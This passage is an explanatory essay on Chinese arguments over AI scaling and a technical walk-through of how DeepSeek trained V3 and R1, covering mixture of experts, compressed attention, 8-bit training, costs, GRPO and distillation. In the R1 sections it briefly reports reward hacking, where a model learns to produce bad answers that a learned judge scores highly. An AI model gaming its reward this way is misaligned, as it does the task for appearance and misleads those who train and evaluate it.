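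It is harder to rule out that the controls influenced Zeng's statement, because its source was published on 10 October 2022, three days after the controls. But the headline was about his team's plan to spend twenty years or more on brain-like AI, and a programme that long is unlikely to be a reaction to the controls, or even to the August letter.

Belief in scaling is as old as doubt about it, and both predate the export controls. According to Fortune (2025), Liang was buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, when a business partner found it hard to take his talk of a 10,000-chip cluster seriously.

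Most of the other statements that Hannas and colleagues quote date from 2023 and 2024, after both the export controls and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT led journalists everywhere to ask scientists about language models, so timing alone can't separate the effects of the two events. But scarcity isn't necessary for this kind of doubt, since Yann LeCun at Meta, François Chollet at Google and Gary Marcus were making similar criticisms in the United States, which had no shortage of chips. Chollet complained that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room".

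The Chinese scientists' objections mostly concern causal reasoning, embodiment, the brain and values. But Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, said in 2024 that language models consume too much data and compute, and Zhang, Xu and Poo also raise efficiency. None of them mentions export controls in the passages that Hannas and colleagues quote. Expensive training is a drawback anywhere, though a chip shortage must make it feel more urgent.

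Official plans follow a similar pattern. In May 2023 the Beijing city government called for "exploring new paths" to general AI, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. This was the last of five items on AI technology, after four on large models, and the plan's opening section covered securing more compute. (The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and the plan counts large models as an example of it.) In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science, also urged the country to pursue general AI in several ways, and a month later Beijing's Haidian district issued a three-year plan for embodied AI. In the parts that Hannas and colleagues report, none of these officials cites a lack of chips as a reason for the alternatives. The Beijing plan reads more like a hedge, since the city wanted more compute and better large models, along with other options in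 case they fell short.

The Chinese government may also be drawn to systems with built-in values because large language models are hard to control and censor. This is an inference by Hannas and colleagues, but it fits Zhu's emphasis on values, and the motive would apply even if China had all the chips it wanted. Career interests probably matter too, since Zhu and Zeng run laboratories devoted to the alternatives, just as Liang runs a company devoted to language models.

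Chips come into the argument later, in the January 2025 interview, where Yuan records Zhu as accepting that general AI depends on data, computing power and chips. But Zhu added that the United States had promoted a story that these were "insurmountable barriers" for everyone else, and that this story drew capital to America and discouraged other countries from trying. He wanted China to end its dependence on foreign technology and foreign ideas, and he used the chip problem to win support for a programme he already had.

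Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), a commentary on BIGAI's work, openly connects President Trump's semiconductor restrictions with what it presents as China's turn to redesigning machine cognition. It also describes a Shanghai incubator, launched in August 2025, for companies of the "post-language-model era". One of these companies makes RAGFlow, a tool for supplying documents to language models.

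Among the scientists, Pan and colleagues come closest to naming scarcity as a reason. They open *SpikingBrain* with the resources that scaling requires, call high performance "under limited resources" a critical research goal, and list training on non-Nvidia chips as another objective. They do not mention the export controls, but a Chinese laboratory that could buy all the Nvidia chips it needed would probably not have gone to such trouble to use MetaX processors. The shortage therefore probably influenced this project, especially its choice of hardware. Seven months later, however, the team converted SpikingBrain2.0 on 32 Nvidia A100s.

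## How did DeepSeek train V3 and R1 on restricted chips?

DeepSeek stayed on the scaling route and tried to get more out of each chip. It released V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. A reasoning model works through long intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek trained both on H800s. Both models are now outdated. The best public models of December 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek's methods are still worth studying because it published them in enough detail for outsiders to check much of the arithmetic.

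The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes four main savings. One, a way of scheduling the work, deals with the H800's links to other chips, which Nvidia had weakened to satisfy US rules. The other three would help a lab with any kind of chip, and they were valuable to DeepSeek because it had few chips.

### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. In 58 of its 61 layers, V3 replaces this network with 257 small ones called experts. One of them processes every token, and a router picks 8 of the other 256 for each token.

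To choose, the router compares the token's current vector u with a vector e_i that belongs to expert i:

s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i).

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The 8 experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighting each by its score divided by the sum of the 8 scores.

V3 saves computation by using only a few of its experts for each token. According to its published dimensions, V3 has 257 experts in each of 58 layers, and each expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. Together, the experts hold about 656 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. Each token uses only 9 experts per layer, or about 23 billion parameters. Attention and the remaining parts bring the active parameters to 37 billion.

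*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token. Training a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters takes 394 billion, and training Meta's dense Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, takes 2,448 billion. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did better overall than either.

If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold those experts fall behind while the others sit idle, and the rarely used experts learn little. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek mostly avoided this penalty by giving each expert a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when it picks experts but not when it weights their outputs. After every training step, the software lowered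 the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raised that of underused ones by the same amount. DeepSeek kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

A mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic a model needs, but not the memory. Even at 8 bits each, 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB, more than the 640 GB in a server with eight H800s. The experts therefore have to be spread across many chips, and tokens have to be sent between them. The H800's slow links handle this traffic badly, but DeepSeek accepted more of it in order to need far fewer operations.

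### Multi-head latent attention

Each time a model adds a token to its answer, attention uses the keys and values of every earlier token, which are vectors that serve as the token's label and content. The chip stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Attention runs in many parallel "heads" that compute different relationships between tokens, and in the standard design each head has its own keys and values.

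V3 has 128 heads per layer, and each head works with vectors of 128 numbers. With standard attention, the cache for one token would therefore hold

2 × 128 × 128 × 61 = 1,998,848 numbers,

which take up about 4.0 MB at two bytes each. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V2, the previous model, compresses this. A matrix that the model learns in training turns the token's 7,168 numbers into a short vector c of 512 numbers, and two more matrices recover the keys and values of all the heads from c:

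c = W_down · h, keys = W_K · c, values = W_V · c.

The chip stores only c and 64 further numbers that record the token's position, which all heads share. One token then needs

(512 + 64) × 61 = 35,136 numbers,

or about 70 KB, 57 times less. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest that V3 accepts, the cache shrinks from about 512 GB to 9 GB. The larger cache would fill more than six H800s for a single user, and the smaller one takes up about a ninth of one chip.

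The factor of 57 overstates DeepSeek's lead, since its competitors Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 did not use standard attention either. Both let groups of heads share keys and values. Zhao and colleagues put the two models' caches at 328 KB and 516 KB per token, which is 4.7 and 7.3 times the size of V3's.

This saving lets each chip serve more users or longer texts, which helps any company, especially one that cannot easily buy more chips. It does not compensate for any restriction imposed by the export rules, because the hardware limit here is memory, and the H800 matches the H100 in memory.

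DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the token after the next one. When generating text, V3 can predict two tokens at a time and then check the second. Zhao and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of these second predictions pass the check, which makes V3 generate text about 1.8 times as fast.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Most labs trained their models with 16-bit numbers. An H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast, and they take up half the memory and bandwidth. But 8 bits allow only 256 different patterns, and the format DeepSeek chose cannot represent numbers above 448 or nonzero numbers below about 0.002.

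The standard way to fit data into this range is to scale a whole table of numbers so that its largest entry becomes 448. A single outlier can then make the smaller entries inaccurate. If the largest entry is 1,000, the scaling factor is 0.448, and an entry of 0.002 becomes 0.0009, which rounds to zero. DeepSeek instead used a separate factor for every 128 numbers in a token's vector and for every block of 128 × 128 parameters. In a group whose largest entry is 1, the factor is 448, so an entry of 0.002 becomes 0.896, which rounds to 0.875, an error of about 2%.

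The H800 loses precision when it multiplies matrices in 8-bit mode. Multiplying two matrices involves adding up thousands of products, and the chip keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a trial with sums of 4,096 products, DeepSeek's engineers measured errors of up to nearly 2%. They solved this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. They also kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at 16 or 32 bits, and stored a master copy of the parameters at 32 bits.

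DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training. By the corrected scaling formula, a model of Chinchilla's size would need about 19% more compute to make up a 0.25% difference. The true difference may be smaller, since 0.25% is an upper bound and lies within the random variation between runs. Even if the loss were 0.25% higher, 8-bit training would be worthwhile as long as it raised the overall speed by more than about a fifth.

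Zhao and colleagues say V3 was the first openly released large model to use 8-bit training. Like the smaller cache, 8-bit training is unrelated to the H800's particular restrictions, because the H100 handles 8-bit numbers the same way.

### Hiding the H800's slow links

The eight H800s in each server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between neighbouring chips. NVLink gives each H800 400 GB per second in total, or 200 GB per second in each direction, of which about 160 is usable. The InfiniBand network between servers gives each chip 50 GB per second, of which about 40 is usable.

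DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 stages and ran each stage on different chips. Within a stage, it spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, with four experts on each chip. In every layer with experts, each token had to travel to the chips that held its 8 experts, and the results had to travel back. These transfers took about as long as the computation itself. If the chips had waited for each transfer to finish, they would have been idle for about half of the run.

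DeepSeek's answer was a schedule called DualPipe, which makes the chips handle two batches of text at once. While they compute attention or run the experts for one batch, the links carry the tokens of the other. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass (backpropagation) of another. The line also takes in batches at both ends, which shortens the time that stations wait for their first piece of work and after their last. In a standard schedule with P stages, this waiting time is

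(P − 1) × (F + B),

where F is the time for a forward pass through one stage and B the time for a backward pass. With DualPipe it is

(P/2 − 1) × (FB + B − 3W),

where FB is the time for a merged forward and backward pass, and W is the part of the backward pass that deals with the parameters. Suppose that F is 1, B is 2, W is 1 and FB is 3. With 16 stages, the standard schedule wastes 15 × 3 = 45 units of time and DualPipe wastes 7 × 2 = 14. The price is memory, since each chip has to hold two copies of its share of the model. In practice, by Zhao and colleagues' measurements, waiting of this kind took 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second training step.

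The engineers also changed the model to suit the network. A token's eight experts could be in eight different servers, so the token might have to cross the slow InfiniBand network eight times. V3 limits the router to experts in at most four servers. The token crosses once to each server, and the faster NVLink passes it on to the right chips there. This halves the maximum InfiniBand traffic per token, but the router must sometimes pass over the expert with the best score.

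Third, DeepSeek trained without tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each matrix multiplication across several chips. The technique requires constant traffic over NVLink, and the H800's reduced bandwidth made it inefficient for training. To avoid it, DeepSeek had to save memory elsewhere, for example by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass.

These measures worked, but managing the traffic occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, which could otherwise have done arithmetic. Scheduling also can't help much when a single user is waiting for an answer. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 can produce at most 67 tokens per second for each user when its experts communicate over InfiniBand. The same calculation gives about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system that joins 72 newer chips with links of 900 GB per second.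 Both figures are theoretical limits, and nobody had tested the second, but DeepSeek's software could not come close to making up for an eighteenfold difference in link speed.

Zhao and colleagues also write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek installed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints."

### Operations and the share of peak speed

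The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D gives an estimate of V3's training compute. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens,

C ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

more than five times as much as Chinchilla. V3 was an efficient model, but it was also a large training run by any earlier standard.

DeepSeek reports that this main stage of training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. That is 9.59 billion chip-seconds, so each chip averaged about 343 trillion useful operations per second, or 35% of its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. Including the attention work that the rule leaves out raises the count to 250 billion operations per token and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in total, which is 39% of the peak. Zhao and colleagues measured 38.9% on the cluster when they counted operations this way, and 43.7% when they also counted the half of the attention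 table that a language model never uses.

Reaching about 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak is normal for a large training run. But V3 did most of its multiplications in 8-bit mode, where the peak is twice as high, so it reached only about 20% of that peak. The traffic between experts, the processing units set aside to manage it, and the parts left at higher precision probably offset much of the gain from 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek's largest saving therefore came from reducing the number of operations V3 needed, not from performing them faster.

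### What the $5.576 million covers

The best-known figure about V3 is its training cost, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying the GPU-hours used in the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training (learning to follow instructions) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
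| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states directly below these figures that they exclude earlier research and experiments. In full, the omissions are considerable:

- Experiments. The trial of 8-bit training alone required the larger of the two test models in both an 8-bit and a 16-bit version. Two such runs on a trillion tokens come to about 8% of V3's main training.
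- Failed or abandoned runs. The final run went smoothly and never had to return to an earlier state, but DeepSeek gives no figure for attempts before it.
- The reasoning model from the R1 series whose answers DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. Its training can hardly fit into 5,000 GPU-hours.
- Staff, and the work of collecting and cleaning the data.
- The purchase of the hardware. By a cost model that Zhao and colleagues use, the network for 2,048 chips would alone cost about $9 million.
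- Inference for the people who use the model.

The final training used the 2,048 chips for about 57 days. A lab also needs its cluster for the rest of the year, and renting these chips for a full year at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $36 million.

In January 2025 DeepSeek's claims of low cost led investors around the world to sell technology shares, as CTV News recalled later that year. Commentators have compared DeepSeek's figure with that of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who said in 2023 that training the company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* makes this comparison and adds that industry experts doubt DeepSeek's numbers. But Altman gave no breakdown, so his figure may include the research and experiments that DeepSeek left out, and it concerns models from at least a year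 and a half earlier.

DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours for V3 are plausible. Anyone can download the model and count its parameters, and training it on 14.8 trillion tokens at a normal share of the chips' peak speed would take about as long as DeepSeek says. This doesn't prove the claim, because outsiders can't check the number of tokens, and a less efficient run would have taken more hours to reach the same result. But the claim doesn't require a secret cluster or extraordinary efficiency. The figure covers only the cost of repeating the final training run, for someone who already has the design, data, software and staff. The mistake was to treat it as the cost of building a company that can make such a model.

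### R1 and rewards that a computer can check

DeepSeek made R1 using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Labs had already used this method to make chatbots helpful and polite, usually with rewards from a second neural network trained to imitate human preferences. The second network is unnecessary for mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, which is what had drawn Liang to these subjects.

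*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the rewards used in training. For a mathematical problem, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known solution, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the software ran the model's code on test cases. A second, equally weighted reward went to answers that kept the reasoning and the final answer in separate marked sections. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The training set for R1 included 26,000 mathematical questions, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. It contained no proofs, because a simple program cannot tell whether a proof is correct.

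The team had two reasons to avoid a neural network as judge. During long training, the model tends to learn to produce bad answers that the judge scores highly, a problem known as reward hacking. Retraining the judge to fix this also takes additional compute.

### Group relative policy optimisation

A model learns more from a correct answer to a question it usually gets wrong, so reinforcement learning needs an estimate of the expected reward to compare each reward against. The most common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, called a value model, to make this estimate. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so for V3 it would have required memory for hundreds of billions of additional parameters.

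Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had developed for earlier work on mathematics, replaces the value model with an average. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm judges each answer against the rest of the group. If the rewards are r_1 to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

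Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. If all four are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

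The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to increase

J = average over the group of [ min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · D_i ].

Here ρ_i is the probability that the adjusted model gives to answer i, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so that the model gains nothing by changing too far in one step. D_i measures how far the model has moved from a reference version of itself:

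D_i = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1,

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model and the reference version give to the answer. The constant β sets how much this counts.

Before the adjustment, every ratio is 1, and J is (1.73 − 3 × 0.58) / 4, which is zero apart from rounding. If the adjustment doubles the probability of the correct answer and halves that of the wrong ones, J rises to (2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.5 × 0.58) / 4, or about 0.65. If the reference version is the model as it was before the step, the last term subtracts only about 0.0003, because the team set β to 0.001. For R1 they set ε to 10, which lets an answer become 11 times as probable before clipping begins, because a tighter limit had discarded too much of what the model could learn.

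GRPO uses fewer computing resources than PPO but is not clearly better. On a 16-billion-parameter model, Guo and colleagues found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO also requires the model to write many answers to each question. DeepSeek generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, later raised to 65,536. Much of the computation in this kind of training is therefore inference, so V3's small cache and fast generation helped DeepSeek train R1 as well as run it.

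### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model (V3 before post-training), without any worked examples by people. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as the model rechecked its own work more often.

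R1-Zero started from V3's base model, which had already seen many worked solutions because its training data contained a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say that some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though the team did not include them on purpose. Part of R1's ability may therefore come from compute that OpenAI paid for, but nobody has published an estimate of how much. The team believes that reinforcement learning brought out potential the base model already had.

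R1-Zero was also unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it followed instructions badly. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and went through four stages:

1. It trained the model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning. These came from R1-Zero, and people and V3 then rewrote them.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an additional reward for keeping to one language. This made the model slightly worse at programming.
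3. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained the base model on all of them.
4. It ran a last round of 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. For general requests the reward came from neural networks after all, but only in the final 400 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

The table compares the results with those of V3 and of OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model at the time. OpenAI itself reported most of the o1 scores.

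| | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics (points out of 15) | 3.3 | – | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair (%) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
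| SimpleQA, factual knowledge (%) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| IFEval, following instructions (%) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 | – |

R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests but was well behind it in factual knowledge. The 2025 AIME is a better test of mathematics than the 2024 AIME because its problems appeared after DeepSeek had trained the model. R1 did only a little worse on the 2025 problems, so it had not simply memorised solutions. Its gain over V3 in software repair was modest. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on these tasks because each attempt takes a long time to check.

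R1 saved on training but used far more compute for each answer. It solved 61.8% of a set of problems from 2024 mathematics contests, using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. An answer twelve times as long occupies a chip for much longer, so a company short of chips can serve fewer people with such a model.

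### What R1 cost

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but did not publish its training cost until September, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. Training R1-Zero took 512 H800s about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning for R1 took the same chips about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and producing the training examples took another 5,000. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

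Some news reports presented the cost of R1's final training run as the full price of the model, but Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that it came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Together, the two final training runs cost about $5.9 million in rented chip time, and R1 accounts for a twentieth of that.

The omissions are of the same kind as for V3. DeepSeek first tried the method on a model with 30 billion parameters, using A100s it already owned. It also spent time on approaches that failed. One was to reward each step of the reasoning separately, but the team found it hard to define a step and harder to judge whether one was correct. Another was the tree search that had made computers champions at Go, but the possible continuations of a text multiply so much faster than the moves in Go that the search got stuck.

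### The distilled models

DeepSeek also used R1 to improve smaller models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It trained six open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples from the third stage of R1's training. It did not use reinforcement learning on these models.

| | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench, programming (%) |
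|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest of them, which can run on an ordinary laptop, beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but did much worse at science and programming, so it had gained a narrow skill rather than general ability.

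The "reinforcement learning only" row comes from a direct comparison. Guo and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of the reinforcement learning that had produced R1-Zero, and it scored 47.0% on the AIME. The same model scored 72.6% when it was trained on R1's answers instead. For a small model, learning from a strong model's answers thus takes less compute and works better than reinforcement learning alone, but somebody has to train the strong model first.

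The success of the reinforcement learning depended on model size. In early trials with a dense model of 7 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 16 billion, the team saw no real improvement on the AIME, and the answers became longer but repetitive. Clear gains came only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. The one exception in the paper was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. Specialised training beforehand can evidently make up for some of the difference in size, though 22.3% is still far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.

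The DeepSeek-R1 paper calls distillation economical and effective, but does not present R1 as a way around scale. It says that going beyond "the boundaries of human intelligence" may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, both of which need more compute.

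## How did R1 change the Chinese argument about reaching AGI?

Every side of the Chinese argument about scaling found support in R1. Some commentators concluded that a leading model no longer required massive compute. Many researchers and investors thought DeepSeek had made scaling cheaper without replacing it. Some of the older critics pointed out that R1 was still a language model, so their objections about brains and bodies still applied. Few people held only one of these views, and several of the articles discussed below contain two.

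### The claim that DeepSeek broke the scaling law

The boldest claim was that DeepSeek had broken the scaling law with better algorithms. Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, made it in *AI时代的技术突破与风险反思* (2025), where he equated the scaling law with getting miracles by brute force (大力出奇迹).

Wang's comparison of R1 with Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI had just released, weakens his own argument. He wrote that Grok 3 used 200,000 H100s and 260 times as much electricity as R1. He gave no source for these figures, but he accepted that Grok 3 performed better. If so, a lab with far more chips could still use them to build a better model, as the scaling laws predict. Later in the article, he attributed AI's continuing progress to accumulated compute as well as better models. He also thought people should improve the uses of AI before pursuing AGI, so he wasn't looking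 for a cheap route to it.

The popular press made similar claims. *锚定AI普惠“新坐标”* (2025), on the state-media website Huanqiu, credits DeepSeek with ending the industry's dependence on piling up compute. *AI大模型之战* (2025), in the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly, connects R1 directly to the export controls, arguing that the United States could neither completely cut off the flow of hardware nor stop algorithms from becoming more efficient.

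In *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* (2025), Wu Yanjun, deputy director of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, described DeepSeek's method as using software to make up for hardware (以软补硬) and thought it had brought the scaling law to a turning point. To show how much software can do, he cited a test in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology multiplied two tables of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers. A simple program in Python, a slow programming language, took 25,552 seconds. The best version took 0.41 seconds, about 63,000 times as fast.

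Software tuning can produce a gain of that size only once. The Python program used almost none of the processor's capacity, while the best version reached 40% of the theoretical peak, so at most another factor of 2.5 remained. AI labs had been using tuned software for years before DeepSeek, and V3's training reached a similar share of its chips' 16-bit peak. DeepSeek's largest savings came from needing fewer operations, which the matrix test doesn't illustrate. Wu Yanjun did not think software had solved the problem, and listed the limits on Nvidia's supply and the dominance of its CUDA software among the main obstacles to Chinese self-reliance in AI.

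The size of DeepSeek's own models is the best reason to doubt that massive compute has become unnecessary. Training V3 took more than five times as many operations as training Chinchilla, and the reinforcement learning behind R1 did not really improve small models in DeepSeek's early trials.

### Li Guojie on conjectures and costs

Li Guojie, a computer architect at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, was more careful. On 3 February, two weeks after R1's release, he submitted *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* (2025), an essay on what DeepSeek meant for AI's development path. He wrote that DeepSeek had broken the superstition that high compute and high investment were the only way to develop AI.

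Li also thought it unscientific to treat the scaling law as an axiom. Newton's laws have passed countless tests, whereas the scaling law is a generalisation that OpenAI and other companies drew from a few years of building large models. He wrote that for a scientist it is a conjecture about where a technology is heading, and for an investor it is a bet on one technical route.

Li is right that the law is an empirical finding, but this doesn't show that it will fail. The researchers who published it in 2020 also presented it that way. Such a regularity may or may not hold beyond the range people have tested.

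His argument about the resources scaling needs is stronger. He wrote that steady gains in performance require exponential growth in model size, data and compute. By his figures, parameters grew about 10-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, training chips nearly 24-fold and total compute nearly 70-fold. He gave no source, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so these can only be estimates. They are at least plausible together, since compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, which would imply about seven times as much training text.

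The corrected scaling formula supports Li's general point, since each halving of the part of the loss that a model can reduce takes about 50 times as much compute. Li expected this growth to stop eventually, as it did for the speed of airliners and the clock rates of processors. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show when the growth will stop or how capable models will be by then.

Li also wrote that there was no basis for claiming that scaling had ended. He estimated that the connections in artificial networks were still at least a hundred times less complex than the brain's, and thought only future results could show whether further growth would justify its cost. But he saw signs of trouble in statements by Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, that scaling had reached a ceiling, and in the delay of GPT-5, which might mean that larger models were bringing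 less improvement. The delay turned out to be weak evidence, because OpenAI released GPT-5 that August.

### Computing power against compute efficiency

Li wanted the field to pay more attention to compute efficiency (算效) and less to raw computing power (算力). Borrowing terms from economics, he thought DeepSeek marked AI's move from extensive growth, which comes from adding more inputs, to intensive growth, which comes from using them better. He hoped machines would eventually use energy as sparingly as the brain, and mentioned Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation", in which a program is inseparable from the analogue hardware it runs on and dies with it.

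His most striking example of low cost is s1, a reasoning model that a Stanford team under Fei-Fei Li trained for less than $50, using 16 H100s for 26 minutes (about 7 GPU-hours). Li reported that it did better than OpenAI's o1-preview. But the team started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and trained it on reasoning produced by a Google model. The $50 covers neither, so s1 shows how cheaply a lab can add a skill to a model that somebody else has already paid to develop. Li conceded that such a model might be less general than those of the big companies.

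Li wrote that DeepSeek's success did not refute the importance of compute, and he expected inference to become the main source of demand for it. He also worried about funding, citing figures that put American investment in generative AI in 2023 at $22.46 billion, about 35 times China's $650 million. He suspected a bubble in the American enthusiasm for compute, but he called normal financial support necessary for developing AI.

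*智能计算技术的历史性突破与巨大挑战* (2025), which Li finished in mid-December 2024, five weeks before R1, helps show what the model changed. He had already written there that the scaling law might have hit a ceiling, though models might keep growing for some years. He called the shortage of compute the bottleneck for AI in the near future. His first remedy was radically new chips and computer designs, which he hoped would be a thousand times as fast, followed by better algorithms, quantum computing and light-based computing. He also complained that computing centres serving mainly companies used only 10% to 15% of their capacity, so doubling that share would be worth as much as doubling the number of chips.

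R1 changed Li's view of what China could do about the compute shortage. In December he was looking mainly to hardware that did not exist yet. In February he could point to a Chinese company that had built a leading model with chips it already had, and he urged others to look for every possible saving in algorithms and software. He had doubts about scaling before R1, and he was still not certain afterward.

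### From general to special, or the other way round?

Li's essay is least convincing when it contrasts two paths to AGI. He wrote that OpenAI goes "from general to special" (由通到专), first building the largest general model it can and then distilling it into models for particular industries. He wrote that DeepSeek goes "from special to general" (由专到通), and gave the example of the mixture-of-experts design, which he described as gathering many small intelligences into a large one.

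V3's experts are parts of one network, not specialist models that DeepSeek built separately and then joined, though the name "expert" probably encouraged that interpretation. DeepSeek trained them all together from the start, on the same text, to predict the next token. For each token, the router picks 464 experts across V3's layers, and it may pick quite different ones for the next word, even within a sentence about medicine. During training, experts can come to handle certain kinds of text more than others, but nobody assigns them a subject, and none could answer a question alone.

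Li expected this path to raise engineering problems such as connecting the models, agreeing on common data formats and distributing work evenly. V3 has only the last of these problems, because its experts were never separate models.

DeepSeek actually followed a sequence closer to the one Li attributed to OpenAI. It trained a large general model, V3, turned it into R1 and then distilled R1 into smaller models. So R1 shows that a lab can go from general to special at lower cost.

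A looser version of Li's claim, about the choice of training tasks rather than experts, is easier to defend. DeepSeek concentrated on language, mathematics and code, left out images and sound, and hoped that what its models learned would carry over to other subjects, which is a way of going from special to general. Li left the outcome open and thought the two paths might merge.

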